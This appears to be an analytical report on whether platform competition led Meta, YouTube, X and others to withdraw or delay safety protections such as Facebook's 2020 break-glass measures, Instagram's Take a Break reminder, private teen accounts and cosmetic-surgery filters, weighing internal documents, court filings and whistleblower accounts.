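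Snapchat has a similar feed, called Spotlight, but the Snap exhibits that the Tech Oversight Project lists deal with other matters, such as use of the app during school. They include slides from March 2023 with ideas for improving how people saw Snapchat's effect on young users. According to the group, Snap adopted few or none of them. That is a poor record on well-being, but it is not evidence that Snap rushed out Spotlight without protections to keep up with TikTok.

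## Withdrawing demotions and emergency measures

YouTube was slow to extend its protections for teenagers to Shorts, and a court could check the dates. Switching off a demotion leaves much less evidence. The post stays up, its author gets no notice, and the published rules don't change. Users are also unlikely to notice the change, because they never knew about the protection.

In December 2020, Facebook staff mistakenly switched off three emergency protections too early. One froze comments in groups full of hateful and violent speech, another closed comment threads that filled with incitement, and the third stopped groups from taking names that disputed the election result. Facebook decided not to switch them back on because the lapse was "not likely to be obvious" and it wasn't "worth the risk", according to *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), an unpublished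 draft by staff of the House committee that investigated the riot.

Temporary protections are even easier to lose than permanent demotions, because they end unless somebody makes a case for keeping them. The safety team has to persuade the company again, at a time when the emergency seems to be over.

A company can also weaken a demotion without removing it. After the 2020 election, Facebook halved the score of any post that its classifier gave at least a 50% chance of being hate speech. On 9 December it made this demotion permanent but raised the threshold to 70%. Facebook could truthfully have announced that it was keeping the measure, even though the measure no longer applied to posts rated between 50% and 70%.

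### An engineer's account of borderline content

The most direct claim that competition ended a protection comes from a former Meta engineer whom the BBC calls Tim in a report republished by MyJoyOnline. His team worked on reducing borderline content until, he said, the "business positioning" changed. He said a senior vice-president, who he believed reported directly to Zuckerberg, had decided to stop limiting borderline posts that users were engaging with. He described colleagues as "paranoid and reactive" and looking for another 2% or 3% of revenue in the next quarter. At Meta's 2024 rate of advertising revenue, that would be roughly $800 million to $1.2 billion.

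The BBC reports that senior managers told Tim to allow more of this content to compete with TikTok. But by his account, they "sort of told us that it's because the stock price is down". Tim made the link to TikTok in his own explanation: "You're losing to TikTok, and therefore your stock price must suffer." An executive worried about the share price might have made the same decision if it had fallen for some other reason.

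Other evidence makes this account plausible. In internal research from 2021, collected by Nieman Lab, researchers estimated that teenagers spent two to three times as long on TikTok as on Instagram, and warned that Instagram was probably losing its share of their time. The documents Motyl gave the BBC explain why borderline posts would have looked like a quick way to win back some of that time. People respond disproportionately to posts that outrage them, and the ranking system treats those responses as a sign that they want more.

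None of this confirms that the decision took place. Tim gives no date and doesn't name the executive, and no document supports his account. The most likely year is 2022, when Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value. Meta said in 2023 that it had moved its demotion of borderline content to another system, which may reflect the change Tim described or may be unrelated. Later accounts add no independent evidence. OECD's *Whistleblowers Expose Meta and TikTok's AI Algorithms Amplifying Harmful Content* (2026) states that the companies "deliberately weakened content moderation", but it is an AI-generated summary of the whistleblowers' claims.

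Meta's denial that it deliberately amplifies harmful content for money doesn't settle the matter either. To end a demotion, the company stops multiplying a post's score by a number below 1. That isn't amplification in the usual sense, even though the ranking formula then promotes the post if people react to it. Meta could therefore have done everything Tim described and still regard its denial as accurate.

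Tim is the only witness so far to say that managers withdrew an existing protection because of a named rival. If he is right, the case passes the first two parts of the attribution test, but it fails the third because nobody has published a measurement of what happened to borderline content afterwards. Meta tests many ranking changes on random groups of users, so such figures may well exist. For now the only evidence is one anonymous person's memory, which justifies looking for the records but is too weak to count as a finding.

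### What Facebook switched on for the 2020 election

Records are much better for the break-glass measures, 63 temporary emergency protections that Facebook used around the 2020 presidential election. Some slowed the growth of political groups, and others changed how the feed ranked posts.

An employee called one of these measures "the most meaningful lever we've found to reduce hate speech prevalence". It demoted each post in proportion to the chance that the post broke a rule, so a post with a 10% chance of being hate speech lost 10% of its score. In the earlier notation, the demotion factor d is 1 minus that chance. If the classifier gave the abusive rant in the invented example a 40% chance of being hate speech, the rant's score would fall from 0.83 to 0.498, just behind the holiday photo at 0.50. Turning the measure off would return the rant to the top.

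Removing posts could not have achieved the same thing. Facebook removed posts automatically only where its classifiers had 95% precision, and the employee estimated that they then caught about 1% of hate speech. To catch even 10%, Facebook would have had to accept precision below 25%, so more than three in four removed posts would have been innocent. Demoting an innocent post slightly does much less damage than deleting it, so the employee estimated that demotion could reach up to 20 times as much hate speech.

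Zuckerberg had considered this demotion in April 2020. The committee staff found that he first limited its strength because he was concerned about its effect on meaningful social interactions, the engagement metric Facebook had adopted in 2018. He later allowed it at full strength, but only for emergencies. The hate speech it targeted was present all year, but the demotion was temporary because it reduced engagement.

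Facebook stopped recommending groups that its systems classed as political. Of its earlier recommendations for such groups, 14.6% were for groups that it later took down, compared with 0.8% for other groups. It also capped invitations at 100 per member per day, down from a limit that may have been as high as 2,250. Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* reports that the company cut the cap to 30 after the election.

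Facebook's evidence on how well the measures worked is mixed. One internal estimate was that demoting people who repeatedly shared debunked claims cut views of misinformation in groups by about 42%. But misinformation's share of all views in groups stayed flat, so people may just have been seeing less content from groups overall.

### What was off by 6 January

Facebook set 8 December as its target date for ending the measures. The table shows what happened to seven of them.

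| Measure | Start | End | State before the riot | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demote posts in proportion to the chance of hate speech or incitement | 20 October | 3 December | Off | Back after the riot, off again 25 January |
| Freeze comments in groups with a lot of hate speech | October | 1 December | Off | Back after the riot, off again 29 January |
| Demote people who repeatedly share debunked claims | 5 November | 3 December | Off | Back 14 January, off again 29 January |
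| Favour news publishers with high quality scores | 7 November | 10 December | Off | Back 13 January, off again 16 February |
| Cap group invitations | Mid-October | 16 December | Off | Back after the riot, later off again |
| Halve the score of probable hate speech | 5 November | None | On, with a higher threshold | Lower threshold from 6 January, then permanent in modified form |
| Stop recommending political groups | 20 October | None | On | Permanent |

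Counts of the withdrawn measures differ. The Associated Press found an internal spreadsheet showing that Facebook had rolled back as many as 22 at some point after the election (*Amid the Capitol riot, Facebook faced its own insurrection*, The Philadelphia Inquirer). The committee staff, who had a full list with dates, counted at least 34.

In early December, Facebook also disbanded Civic Integrity, the team of about 300 people that had led its election work, and moved its members to other teams (Riley, 2021, *In internal messages, Facebook staff faulted company over Jan. 6 insurrection*). The committee staff found that managers had been planning this for months, so the quiet after the vote did not prompt it. Samidh Chakrabarti, who ran the team, wanted a working group to study the flood of posts denying the election result. Chakrabarti said Rosen, then head of integrity, refused because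 even studying the problem would "just create momentum and expectation for action".

Meanwhile the Stop the Steal movement, which claimed that fraud had cost Trump the election, was growing on Facebook. Its first group gained more than 360,000 members in less than a day before Facebook removed it. By the end of November the company had identified 321 Stop the Steal groups and acted against 43. On 6 January 2021, Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying Joe Biden's victory. Users reported posts for inciting violence at about seven times the previous week's hourly rate, according to Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response*. That same day, Facebook began switching many of the measures back on.

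The rise in reports doesn't show what effect withdrawing the measures had. Even with every measure in force, a riot on live television would have led to angry posts and people ready to report them. The measures also hadn't contained Stop the Steal in November, when most of them were on. The invitation cap stopped 400 people in the first group from sending more invitations on 4 November and another 250 the next day, but the group still grew enormously. The committee staff blamed Facebook's policies more than its algorithms. Facebook had no rule against denying the election result, so moderators often couldn't act until a group had broken several other rules.

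### Facebook's reasons for ending the measures

One of the three main reasons Facebook gave for ending the measures was that it had always meant them to be temporary. When employees asked at a company meeting whether the "nicer news feed" could stay, managers told them it was never supposed to be permanent (Deccan Herald's *Facebook reverses postelection algorithm changes that boosted news from authoritative sources*). Rosen had said the same in public, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook reveals algorithm changes that prioritize 'authoritative' news outlets*.

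The company also said that the danger had passed. A spokeswoman, Dani Lever, told the Associated Press that Facebook followed signals from its own platform and from law enforcement, and added, "When those signals changed, so did the measures." Facebook's internal measures of violent incitement had returned to pre-election levels by the beginning of December, but it took those readings while the protections were on. The low readings might have meant that people had calmed down or that the demotions were working, which call for opposite decisions. Keeping the demotions on for a random half of users would have shown which explanation was right.

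The third reason, and the company's best argument, was that the measures were blunt. One reduced the spread of any post that had passed through a chain of two or more people. A Facebook data scientist had estimated in 2019 that such controls would cut political misinformation by 25% in links and by half in photos. But Stone told NPR, in a story republished by Michigan Public, that the measure held back harmless posts just as strongly as inflammatory ones, so Facebook used it sparingly. This is a real drawback, since most posts that spread this way are presumably not misinformation. The argument is weaker against proportional demotion, which barely affects posts that the classifier scores as harmless.

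Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Facebook to keep the measures until Georgia's runoff elections on 5 January, which would decide control of the Senate. Facebook held that break-glass measures were for national events that might overwhelm its usual processes. The Markup's *In Georgia, Facebook's Changes Brought Back a Partisan News Feed* (2021) tracked what a panel of users in the state saw, and found that conservative news drew the most engagement among election posts in early December.

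Growth mattered too. In February 2021, Facebook's Growth team "urgently" asked for an end to all the emergency measures on groups. An internal assessment found that the lower invitation limits had reduced accepted invitations by 16–29%, people joining groups by 3–5%, and the number of groups active each day by 1–2%, but found no significant effect on the results the company cared about most. Facebook finished this assessment nearly two months after it first lifted the invitation cap. The Growth team did not get everything it asked for, because Facebook made the ban on recommending political groups permanent around March.

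The case easily passes the first part of the attribution test but fails the second. Haugen said the company had put growth ahead of safety, and the committee staff found plenty of concern about growth and a fear of angering Republicans. None of the reasons they recorded for the rollback involved a rival. Facebook's researchers were worried about TikTok by early 2021, but their worry doesn't explain a decision made in another part of the company.

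Twitter also ended an election measure that month. It had been encouraging people to add a comment before they shared a post, and it returned to one-click sharing after seeing a 20% drop in sharing (Bloomberg's *Facebook, Twitter Reverse Changes Meant to Curb Vote Misinformation*). The election was over, and both Twitter and Facebook said they no longer needed their changes, so the fact that they relaxed protections within weeks of each other doesn't by itself show that they were racing.

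### What the measures did to misinformation

During these weeks, Andrew Guess and colleagues were running an academic experiment on Facebook with Meta. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed and compared it with the normal ranked feed. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed. They concluded that algorithms might not be the root cause of political polarisation, and some readers took the study to mean that ranking does little harm.

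Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Facebook had introduced its break-glass measures during the experiment, so the normal feed was not Facebook's usual one. The published study did not mention the measures. Bagchi and colleagues used a different Meta dataset, covering links to more than a thousand news sources over about a year, and found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by around 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021.

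A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed is set at 100, the share in the ranked feed is 59.1, a gap of 41%. If the emergency measures had lowered the ranked figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 77.8 without them, and the gap would have been 22%. But the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured began on 3 November, so it covers only 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Adjusting for that gives a gap of about 32%. On either calculation, the ranked feed still has a lower untrustworthy share than the chronological one, but the gap is smaller than the original study suggested.

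Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that the results might have been different "if a different content ranking system were used". That is a reasonable caution about applying the findings elsewhere, but readers couldn't learn from it that the system changed partway through the experiment.

The reanalysis has weaknesses of its own. It counts links to outlets with poor ratings for accuracy, while the original study counted posts from users with two or more misinformation reports, so the 24% and the 40.9% measure different things. It also compares periods without a control group, and election falsehoods were probably surging in the same weeks. Bagchi and colleagues note that such a surge would mean the measures had a larger effect than they estimated.

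Facebook's main demotion of low-quality news was off from 10 December to 13 January and again from 16 February, which covers more than 50 of the roughly 125 days in which Bagchi and colleagues found fewer views of untrustworthy content. If the share stayed low on those days, other measures or events must have contributed. The 24% figure is decent evidence that Facebook's feed can show people less misinformation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of withdrawing protections in December. The break-glass case therefore only partly meets the third part of the attribution test.

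### The reversals of 2022 to 2025

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that by the following January, the company had laid off most of the people who reviewed tweets for abuse and inaccuracy, and had restored several accounts it had banned after the riot, including Trump's. Musk said he wanted freer speech, and the debt he had loaded onto the company gave him a reason to cut costs, but neither motive has much to do with competition.

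YouTube banned false claims of election fraud on 9 December 2020, more than a month after the vote. In June 2023 it stopped removing such claims about the 2020 election, arguing that the rule could restrict political speech without doing much to prevent violence. In December 2024 it told reviewers to leave up some videos of public interest unless more than half of the video broke the rules. The previous limit was a quarter. YouTube did not announce the change, which became public when The New York Times reported it the following June. In September 2025 YouTube's parent company told a congressional committee that it would allow some creators banned under old rules on Covid-19 and elections to return.

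As part of its January 2025 changes, Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States, which also withdrew a demotion. When an outside fact-checker rated a post false, Facebook had labelled it and shown it to fewer people. It had also reduced the reach of accounts that collected several such ratings. Meta replaced the programme with Community Notes, in which users write corrections that appear once people who usually disagree with each other rate them as helpful. A note does not reduce the reach of the post it corrects.

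### Political pressure or a cheaper cut?

Pressure from politicians may explain why the companies made so many reversals in three years. Another possible explanation is that once one platform lowered its standards, the others had less to lose by making cuts too, as in the last column of the earlier payoff table, where a company loses the most if it drops a protection alone.

Meta's timing and its choice of what to cut are consistent with a political motive. Republicans had complained for years about fact-checking, and Meta ended it just before Trump returned to office. Meta ended it only in the United States, although its competitor X offers Community Notes in many countries. European regulation may also explain why Meta limited the change to the United States.

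Meta also had political worries about fact-checking long before Musk took over Twitter. In 2020, Facebook's public policy team removed fact-checking strikes from prominent accounts, almost all of them on the right. That November, the company's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, warned colleagues against promising to fact-check Trump once he left office. He wrote that applying the "existing flawed" programme to Trump from the first day would "cause tremendous difficulties", though he conceded that not applying it would also cause difficulties. Kaplan announced the programme's end in 2025.

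The best evidence for the other explanation is that Zuckerberg described Meta's Community Notes as "similar to X". X had shown that a large platform could run without professional fact-checkers, so Meta was less likely to look reckless for doing the same. But Musk said in July 2023 that X's advertising revenue had fallen by about half. The payoff table predicts such a loss for the first firm to drop a protection. That loss may help explain why Meta waited two years, but it doesn't explain why Meta acted in the month of an inauguration.

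X was also not a threat to Meta in the way TikTok was. It was much smaller, and nothing Meta said in January 2025 suggested that users were leaving for it. A rival can influence a company by taking its users or by setting a precedent, and here there is evidence only of a precedent. Some users move to platforms with looser rules. After Facebook and other companies banned many accounts in January 2021, a draft study cited by the committee staff found "substantial intentional movement" to small alternatives, especially Gab. But there is no evidence that this movement influenced Meta's decision four years later.

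For Meta, political pressure is the stronger explanation, though X's precedent probably made the decision easier. YouTube is harder to judge because its 2023 reversal came seven months after Musk's purchase and only a few months after House Republicans had subpoenaed its parent company over moderation, so the timing fits both explanations. All three companies weakened protections, so they pass the first part of the attribution test. X and YouTube fail the second part, and Meta also fails it if the rival has to be a threat rather than an example to follow.

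### What Meta measured afterwards

Meta has published more about the consequences of its reversal than X or YouTube. Its main measure of harm is prevalence, the estimated share of all views that go to content breaking its rules. The table shows the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook over time.

| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
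| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | More people sharing it, and Meta's efforts to reduce mistaken removals |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Higher | Meta's own changes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Higher | Largely better training for reviewers |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The prevalence of violent content roughly tripled in 18 months, from six or seven views in every 10,000 to about 20. The change in reviewer training makes the later figures hard to compare with the earlier ones, so the rise at the start of 2025 is the most informative. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* attributed that rise partly to the company's effort to make fewer mistakes, and *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* again gave the company's own changes as the cause. Meta therefore accepts that its new approach to enforcement let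 more violent content through, although nobody can say how much of the tripling this explains.

Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose much less, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. But *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. The two figures can both be right, because Meta measures views and counts only content that breaks the looser rules it adopted in January 2025. The campaign group also has an interest in alarming numbers.

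Meta can evidently still reduce a kind of content when it wants to. While some other measures got worse, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026, and Meta credited large language models with closing gaps in its enforcement.

The benefits Meta reported are hard to assess. It said that mistaken removals in the United States had fallen at first by half and later by more than 75%. But as Social Media Today observed, a platform that removes less will automatically make fewer mistakes. If a platform removes a million posts and 10% of the removals are wrong, it makes 100,000 mistakes. If it then removes only 400,000 posts at the same error rate, it makes 40,000 mistakes and can report a 60% improvement. Worldwide removals for hateful conduct more than halved in the year to early 2025, so some of the reported gain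 probably came from removing less. Meta did not publish its precision (the share of removals that were correct) for the period before the change, which would have shown whether its decisions became more accurate.

Since then Meta has been replacing many of its human reviewers with AI. Employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that some teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and that the new systems handled nuance poorly and often wrongly removed posts (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. If the employees are right, Meta may be bringing back the wrongful removals that it gave as a reason for loosening its protections.

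## Leaving protective settings off by default

A company can end a demotion without telling anyone, but if Instagram stopped making teenagers' accounts private, parents and journalists would soon notice. This makes safety defaults harder to withdraw than demotions, which gives companies a reason not to introduce such defaults. In 2021, the Instagram team responsible for Take a Break, a reminder to stop scrolling, wanted to test turning it on by default for new teenage users. Leaders refused to allow the test because they saw the feature as a "one-way door" and thought switching it off later would look "really bad", according to *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment*, the brief by school districts suing Meta and other platforms.

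### Why almost nobody used Take a Break

Meta calls it "problematic use" when people spend more time on Instagram than they feel good about. Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in February 2026 that this "definitely happens" (Fortune, 2026). Instagram had introduced one response, Take a Break, in December 2021. It suggests a pause when a session passes a set length, such as 20 minutes. But teenagers had to find the reminder in the settings menu and switch it on. Meta's staff already knew that most users had not heard of its tools and were unlikely to look for them.

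Few people used Instagram's other optional protections either.

| Setting, while optional | Who used it |
|---|---|
| Take a Break | 1.8% of teenagers at one point; 0.2% or fewer by a stricter count |
| Quiet Mode, which silences notifications | 0.26% of Instagram users |
| Hidden like counts | 0.72% of users after launch; 3.48% of young users between January 2023 and March 2025 |
| Limits on comments and messages from strangers | 0.08% of young users |

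The 1.8% comes from an internal document that lawyers for four states showed in court in August 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'* reported that Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, repeatedly said he was unsure whether it was accurate. The lower figure comes from George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's mental well-being team in 2022 and 2023. His team counted only teenagers who switched the reminder on and then took the break (Stanciuc, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, 2026).

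If Instagram had turned the reminder on for all teenagers and half of them had turned it off, it would still have reached almost 28 times as many as the optional version did, even using the highest figure of 1.8%.

Before the launch, Meta staff predicted that more than 99% of teenagers would not use the reminder, and that the optional version would have no effect on time spent or revenue. The second prediction largely follows from the first, because a reminder that hardly anyone sees can't shorten many sessions.

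Volichenko's team argued for making the reminder the default for younger teenagers. He testified that "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," referring to how long and how often people use Meta's apps (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*). He also described a fear of having to explain a drop in these metrics to successive levels of management. According to SBS, leaders also refused to turn on Quiet Mode by default for younger teenagers. Staff had been proposing such features since 2017, but Instagram did not launch one until 2023.

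When Take a Break came out, Mosseri wrote in a blog post that more than 90% of teenagers who turned it on in early tests had kept it on. If 1.8% of teenagers turn it on, out of every 1,000, 18 try the reminder, about 16 keep it and 982 never see it. Parents who read the post could not have known this. Mosseri confirmed in court that Meta had never disclosed how few teenagers used the feature.

Mosseri denied that Instagram had stalled. "Most teens didn't want it," he testified, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026), and he said the company had gone ahead anyway. He also objected to judging Instagram by one feature among many, and pointed out that only one person in 50 posts a photo or video there on a given day. That comparison is weak because everyone on Instagram knows they can post a photo, while low use of a setting buried in a menu could mean either that people don't want it or that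 they don't know it exists.

Many teenagers did want some kind of help. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites a 2023 Instagram presentation, which found that 56% of those surveyed had difficulty managing their time on social media. Those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. An effective reminder might therefore have kept some users who would otherwise have left, but an experiment would have detected the drop in time spent much sooner than the gain in retention.

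Meta made the reminder the default for teenagers in September 2024. The share of 16- and 17-year-olds who have kept it on would be a better test of Mosseri's claim, because younger teenagers need a parent's permission to loosen their settings.

Volichenko said he was told that the well-being team existed mainly to protect Meta in future lawsuits. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers wrote in the June 2026 order that Meta's own documents supported the states' theory that the company's time-limit tools were a "public relations stunt". She was deciding only whether the claim should go to trial, not whether the theory was true.

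Take a Break passes the first part of the attribution test, because Meta withheld the effective version. Volichenko and the internal documents cited time spent, growth and revenue as the reasons, and did not mention a rival. The Information reported that Mosseri had not always followed through on youth safety "under pressure to compete with TikTok", and that Instagram had declined to switch on a tool for hiding offensive words. But the reporters were describing a whole period, so their account is not evidence about the reminder. The case also fails the third part, because the published figures measure how many people used the feature, not how much harm its absence caused.

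### The long argument over private accounts

Only approved followers can see a private Instagram account's posts. In August 2018, Rosen described to Mosseri what could happen without such a barrier. A stranger finds a girl on Instagram or Facebook and sends her a message or a friend request. "That is where all the bad stuff happens," Rosen said. Two months later, The Atlantic published an article about harassment on Instagram that included the experiences of two 14-year-olds.

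In autumn 2019, a Meta researcher interviewed Instagram users in Los Angeles for an hour each. Almost all of them thought that younger people and new users should start with a private account. The researcher also found that the existing private setting was weaker than people expected, because strangers could still tag, mention and message the account's owner. These findings led to recommendations to make all teenagers' accounts private by default and to restrict most of these kinds of contact to people the user was already connected to.

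It took Meta five years to do this for all teenagers. The exhibit numbers below are those in the school districts' brief.

| Date | What happened | Exhibits |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2019 | A Meta researcher recommends private accounts for all teenagers | 332, 113A |
| March 2020 | Staff study safer defaults, and the growth team forecasts a loss of 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year | 333, 7A |
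| April 2020 | Leaders decide against any new default | 334 |
| August 2020 | Five teams recommend a launch, but the growth team objects | 347 |
| January 2021 | TikTok makes accounts of 13- to 15-year-olds private | |
| March 2021 | Instagram announces that adults can no longer message teenagers who don't follow them | 338 |
| July 2021 | Instagram makes private the default for new users under 16 | |
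| September 2024 | Instagram announces Teen Accounts, extending the default to existing teenage users | 341 |

After the April 2020 decision, leaders asked the researchers to "give us a story that frames our decision that we've already made". The researchers then wrote a note arguing that restricting contact would stop new users from forming good connections with people they didn't know. The note can't be the reason for the decision, because they wrote it afterwards, but the concern is reasonable. A 15-year-old who posts drawings or songs may want strangers to find their work, and a private account makes that harder.

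The brief takes its main figures for lost users and prevented interactions from different kinds of evidence. The forecast that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly users comes from a deposition transcript (Exhibit 7A). The estimate that private defaults would prevent 5.4 million unwanted direct-message interactions a day comes from a slide in Exhibit 336 and testimony in Exhibit 113. If both figures are right, the default would have prevented about 1,300 unwanted interactions in its first year for each monthly user Instagram lost.

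The school districts multiplied 5.4 million a day by 365 and accused Meta of allowing 1.9 billion unwanted interactions between adults and minors. But they also describe the 5.4 million simply as unwanted interactions, without saying that all of them involved adults. Some presumably came from spammers or other teenagers, so the number of dangerous contacts is probably much lower, though even 1% of the total would be almost 20 million a year.

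In August 2020, Meta's policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching the protective default. Only the growth team opposed it, forecasting that after five years the default would reduce the number of teenagers using the product each day by 2.2%. One employee called a loss of that size "HUGE". For comparison, Mosseri has said that Instagram fights for gains of 0.01%. Meta did not launch the default that year because, according to an internal document, "the growth impact was too high".

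Instagram launched Reels in the United States the same month. Reels from private accounts went only to followers, so a private default would have kept many teenagers' videos out of the new feed just when Instagram needed people to post there. This may have made leaders less willing to accept the default, but this reason does not appear in any of the documents quoted in the brief. Safety researchers also suggested keeping minors' accounts out of Reels altogether, but Instagram did not do this.

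### TikTok moved first

On 13 January 2021, TikTok made all registered accounts of users aged 13 to 15 private by default, including existing accounts (Han, 2021, *Strengthening privacy and safety for youth on TikTok*). Instagram says it introduced a private default for new teenage users in July 2021, six months later. Instagram users under 16 who already had an account got a notification encouraging them to switch. They got the private default only with Teen Accounts, more than three and a half years after TikTok's change.

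TikTok stopped making young teenagers' accounts public by default before Instagram did, even though its product depends on strangers watching one another's videos. In a simple race to the bottom, TikTok, as the rival taking Instagram's users, would have been the last to make this change. Once it had, Meta could no longer argue that it had to keep young teenagers' accounts public because TikTok did.

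TikTok's change may have pushed Meta to act. Meta's staff were discussing private accounts again by March 2021, two months later. If outsiders judge companies against each other, as in the last column of the earlier payoff table, a company that raises its standards makes the others look worse, so competition can spread protections as well as remove them.

But both companies were also under pressure from governments. In August 2021, Bloomberg Government's *Social Platforms Feel Policy Pressure on Teen Privacy Controls* reported that TikTok, Google and Facebook were all tightening teenagers' privacy settings. A Meta employee complained internally that the new default was about "looking good to regulators" so they wouldn't block a version of Instagram the company was developing for children under 13. The complaint doesn't mention TikTok. It is one employee's opinion, but it is more direct evidence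 of a motive than the order of events is.

The default that Instagram introduced in 2021 was also weaker than the one the researcher had recommended. Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, testified that it was not a true default. New users who gave their age as under 16 saw a screen asking whether they wanted a public or private account, with private already selected. She said Meta knew that fewer teenagers would end up with private accounts this way, and chose this design because of concerns about growth.

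The message restrictions had gaps too. In February 2022, staff discovered that teenagers were still getting message requests from adults they had no connection to, and that adults were sending half of all the requests teenagers received. One cause was that the system did not block senders whose age Instagram couldn't predict. By one internal estimate, 30–40% of teenagers had also registered as adults, so a default for teenagers would have missed them unless Instagram worked out their real age in some other way.

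The employee who complained about regulators also said that the default had "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics". This may still be consistent with the estimate of 5.4 million unwanted interactions, because the default covered only new users under 16 and integrity metrics often count only content that breaks a rule, which an unwelcome message may not do. But the remark is a reason to treat the 5.4 million as a forecast that the 2021 launch did not confirm.

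Meta now cites private accounts as proof that it will accept slower growth to protect teenagers. It says that teenagers placed in Teen Accounts had less unwanted contact, saw less sensitive content and spent less time on Instagram overnight. The internal forecasts confirm that Meta expected private accounts to slow its growth. They also show that it had known about this effect and the likely benefit since 2020, and had put off the decision because growth would slow.

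Private accounts clearly pass the first part of the attribution test but fail the second, because the documents discuss growth, engagement and regulators without mentioning a rival. For the third part, the evidence is the forecast of 5.4 million, which was made before any launch, and Meta's statement about Teen Accounts, which gives no figures. The statement also describes what happened when Meta introduced the protection, which is only indirect evidence of the effects of not having it.

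### Filters that imitated cosmetic surgery

This case concerns camera filters that change faces, not a recommender system that orders a feed. It is relevant because Meta's documents explicitly list competition as a reason for lifting a protection.

Some filters on Instagram reshaped noses and jaws in ways that make-up cannot. In October 2019, Meta temporarily banned these filters while it consulted 18 outside experts. A large majority recommended a permanent ban because of the known effects on body image and mental health. Meta's staff reviewed the research on altered selfies and found links to body dissatisfaction and eating disorders. According to one internal document, the filters were "overwhelmingly used by teen girls".

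Margaret Stewart, a senior employee, asked Mosseri and others to support the ban. John Hegeman, another executive, objected that a blanket ban would "limit our ability to be competitive in Asian markets, including India". Mosseri replied that he agreed with Hegeman but would have framed the argument differently, because Hegeman's version wasn't earning him credibility with Stewart's group. The Tech Oversight Project, which quotes these emails from the trial transcript in *Adam Mosseri Haunted by Past Social Media Addiction Comments, Meta Document Deletion* (2026), accuses Mosseri of wanting to disguise a financial motive. He might only have been giving a colleague advice about tact, but either way he agreed with an argument about competition.

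A decision memo set out two options. Meta could continue the ban, which would ease concerns about well-being and avoid trouble with regulators and the press, but would limit growth. Or it could lift the ban and stop recommending the filters, which would limit growth less but leave what the memo called a "notable well-being risk". According to the school districts, one of the main considerations was "competitiveness/growth", including a fear that any restriction would reduce engagement "if people go elsewhere". A witness also testified that banning such popular filters "would have felt like a competitive loss".

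Mosseri and Zuckerberg both chose the second option. In May 2020, Zuckerberg told product teams to let people create and share the filters but to keep them out of the Effects Gallery, where users browsed for new ones. Going by these dates, the ban lasted about seven months, although the Tech Oversight Project says it lasted about two.

The compromise, like the eligibility rules for recommended posts, would have protected someone who might have tried a filter after seeing it in the gallery. But it did nothing for a girl who already used one every day, and it didn't stop people from seeing their friends' altered faces.

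Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, had warned that lifting the ban would be "a very unwise thing to do". He said critics would "rightly" accuse the company of putting growth ahead of responsibility. Stewart wrote to Zuckerberg that one of her two teenage daughters had been hospitalised twice, partly for body dysmorphia, a disorder in which people fixate on imagined or minor flaws in their appearance. She acknowledged that this might bias her and that there would be no hard data proving harm "for many years, if ever", but she had hoped for a cautious policy in the meantime.

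Her concession points to the best argument for what Zuckerberg did. Most of the evidence against the filters was expert opinion and correlations, and people who already dislike their appearance may be more likely to use a filter. Meta has since similarly argued in court that the states had too little evidence of harm from filters and its other features, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled that they had enough for a trial. According to The Information, Mosseri has defended Meta more broadly by saying that it will make decisions that hurt its business if they are good for people's well-being. In this case, he chose the option that the memo described as better for growth and worse for well-being.

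Neither of the memo's options, as quoted from the transcript, was a ban for teenagers alone. Such a ban would have protected the people the experts worried about most, while reducing growth in Asia less. Instagram may not have been able to enforce it in 2020. It had begun asking new users for a birthdate in December 2019, and in April 2020 an employee estimated that it had an age for only about 55% of people. By August 2026, Meta's policy was already to block teenagers from cosmetic surgery filters, and the company had agreed to block extreme make-up filters as well (Meta, 2026).

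This is the strongest case so far on the second part of the attribution test. The evidence is an email from the time of the decision, a reply from the head of Instagram agreeing with it, and a list of considerations that includes competitiveness. By contrast, the claim that Meta stopped limiting borderline content because of TikTok came from a former engineer speaking anonymously from memory. This case also passes the first part of the test, because Meta lifted a ban that was already in force.

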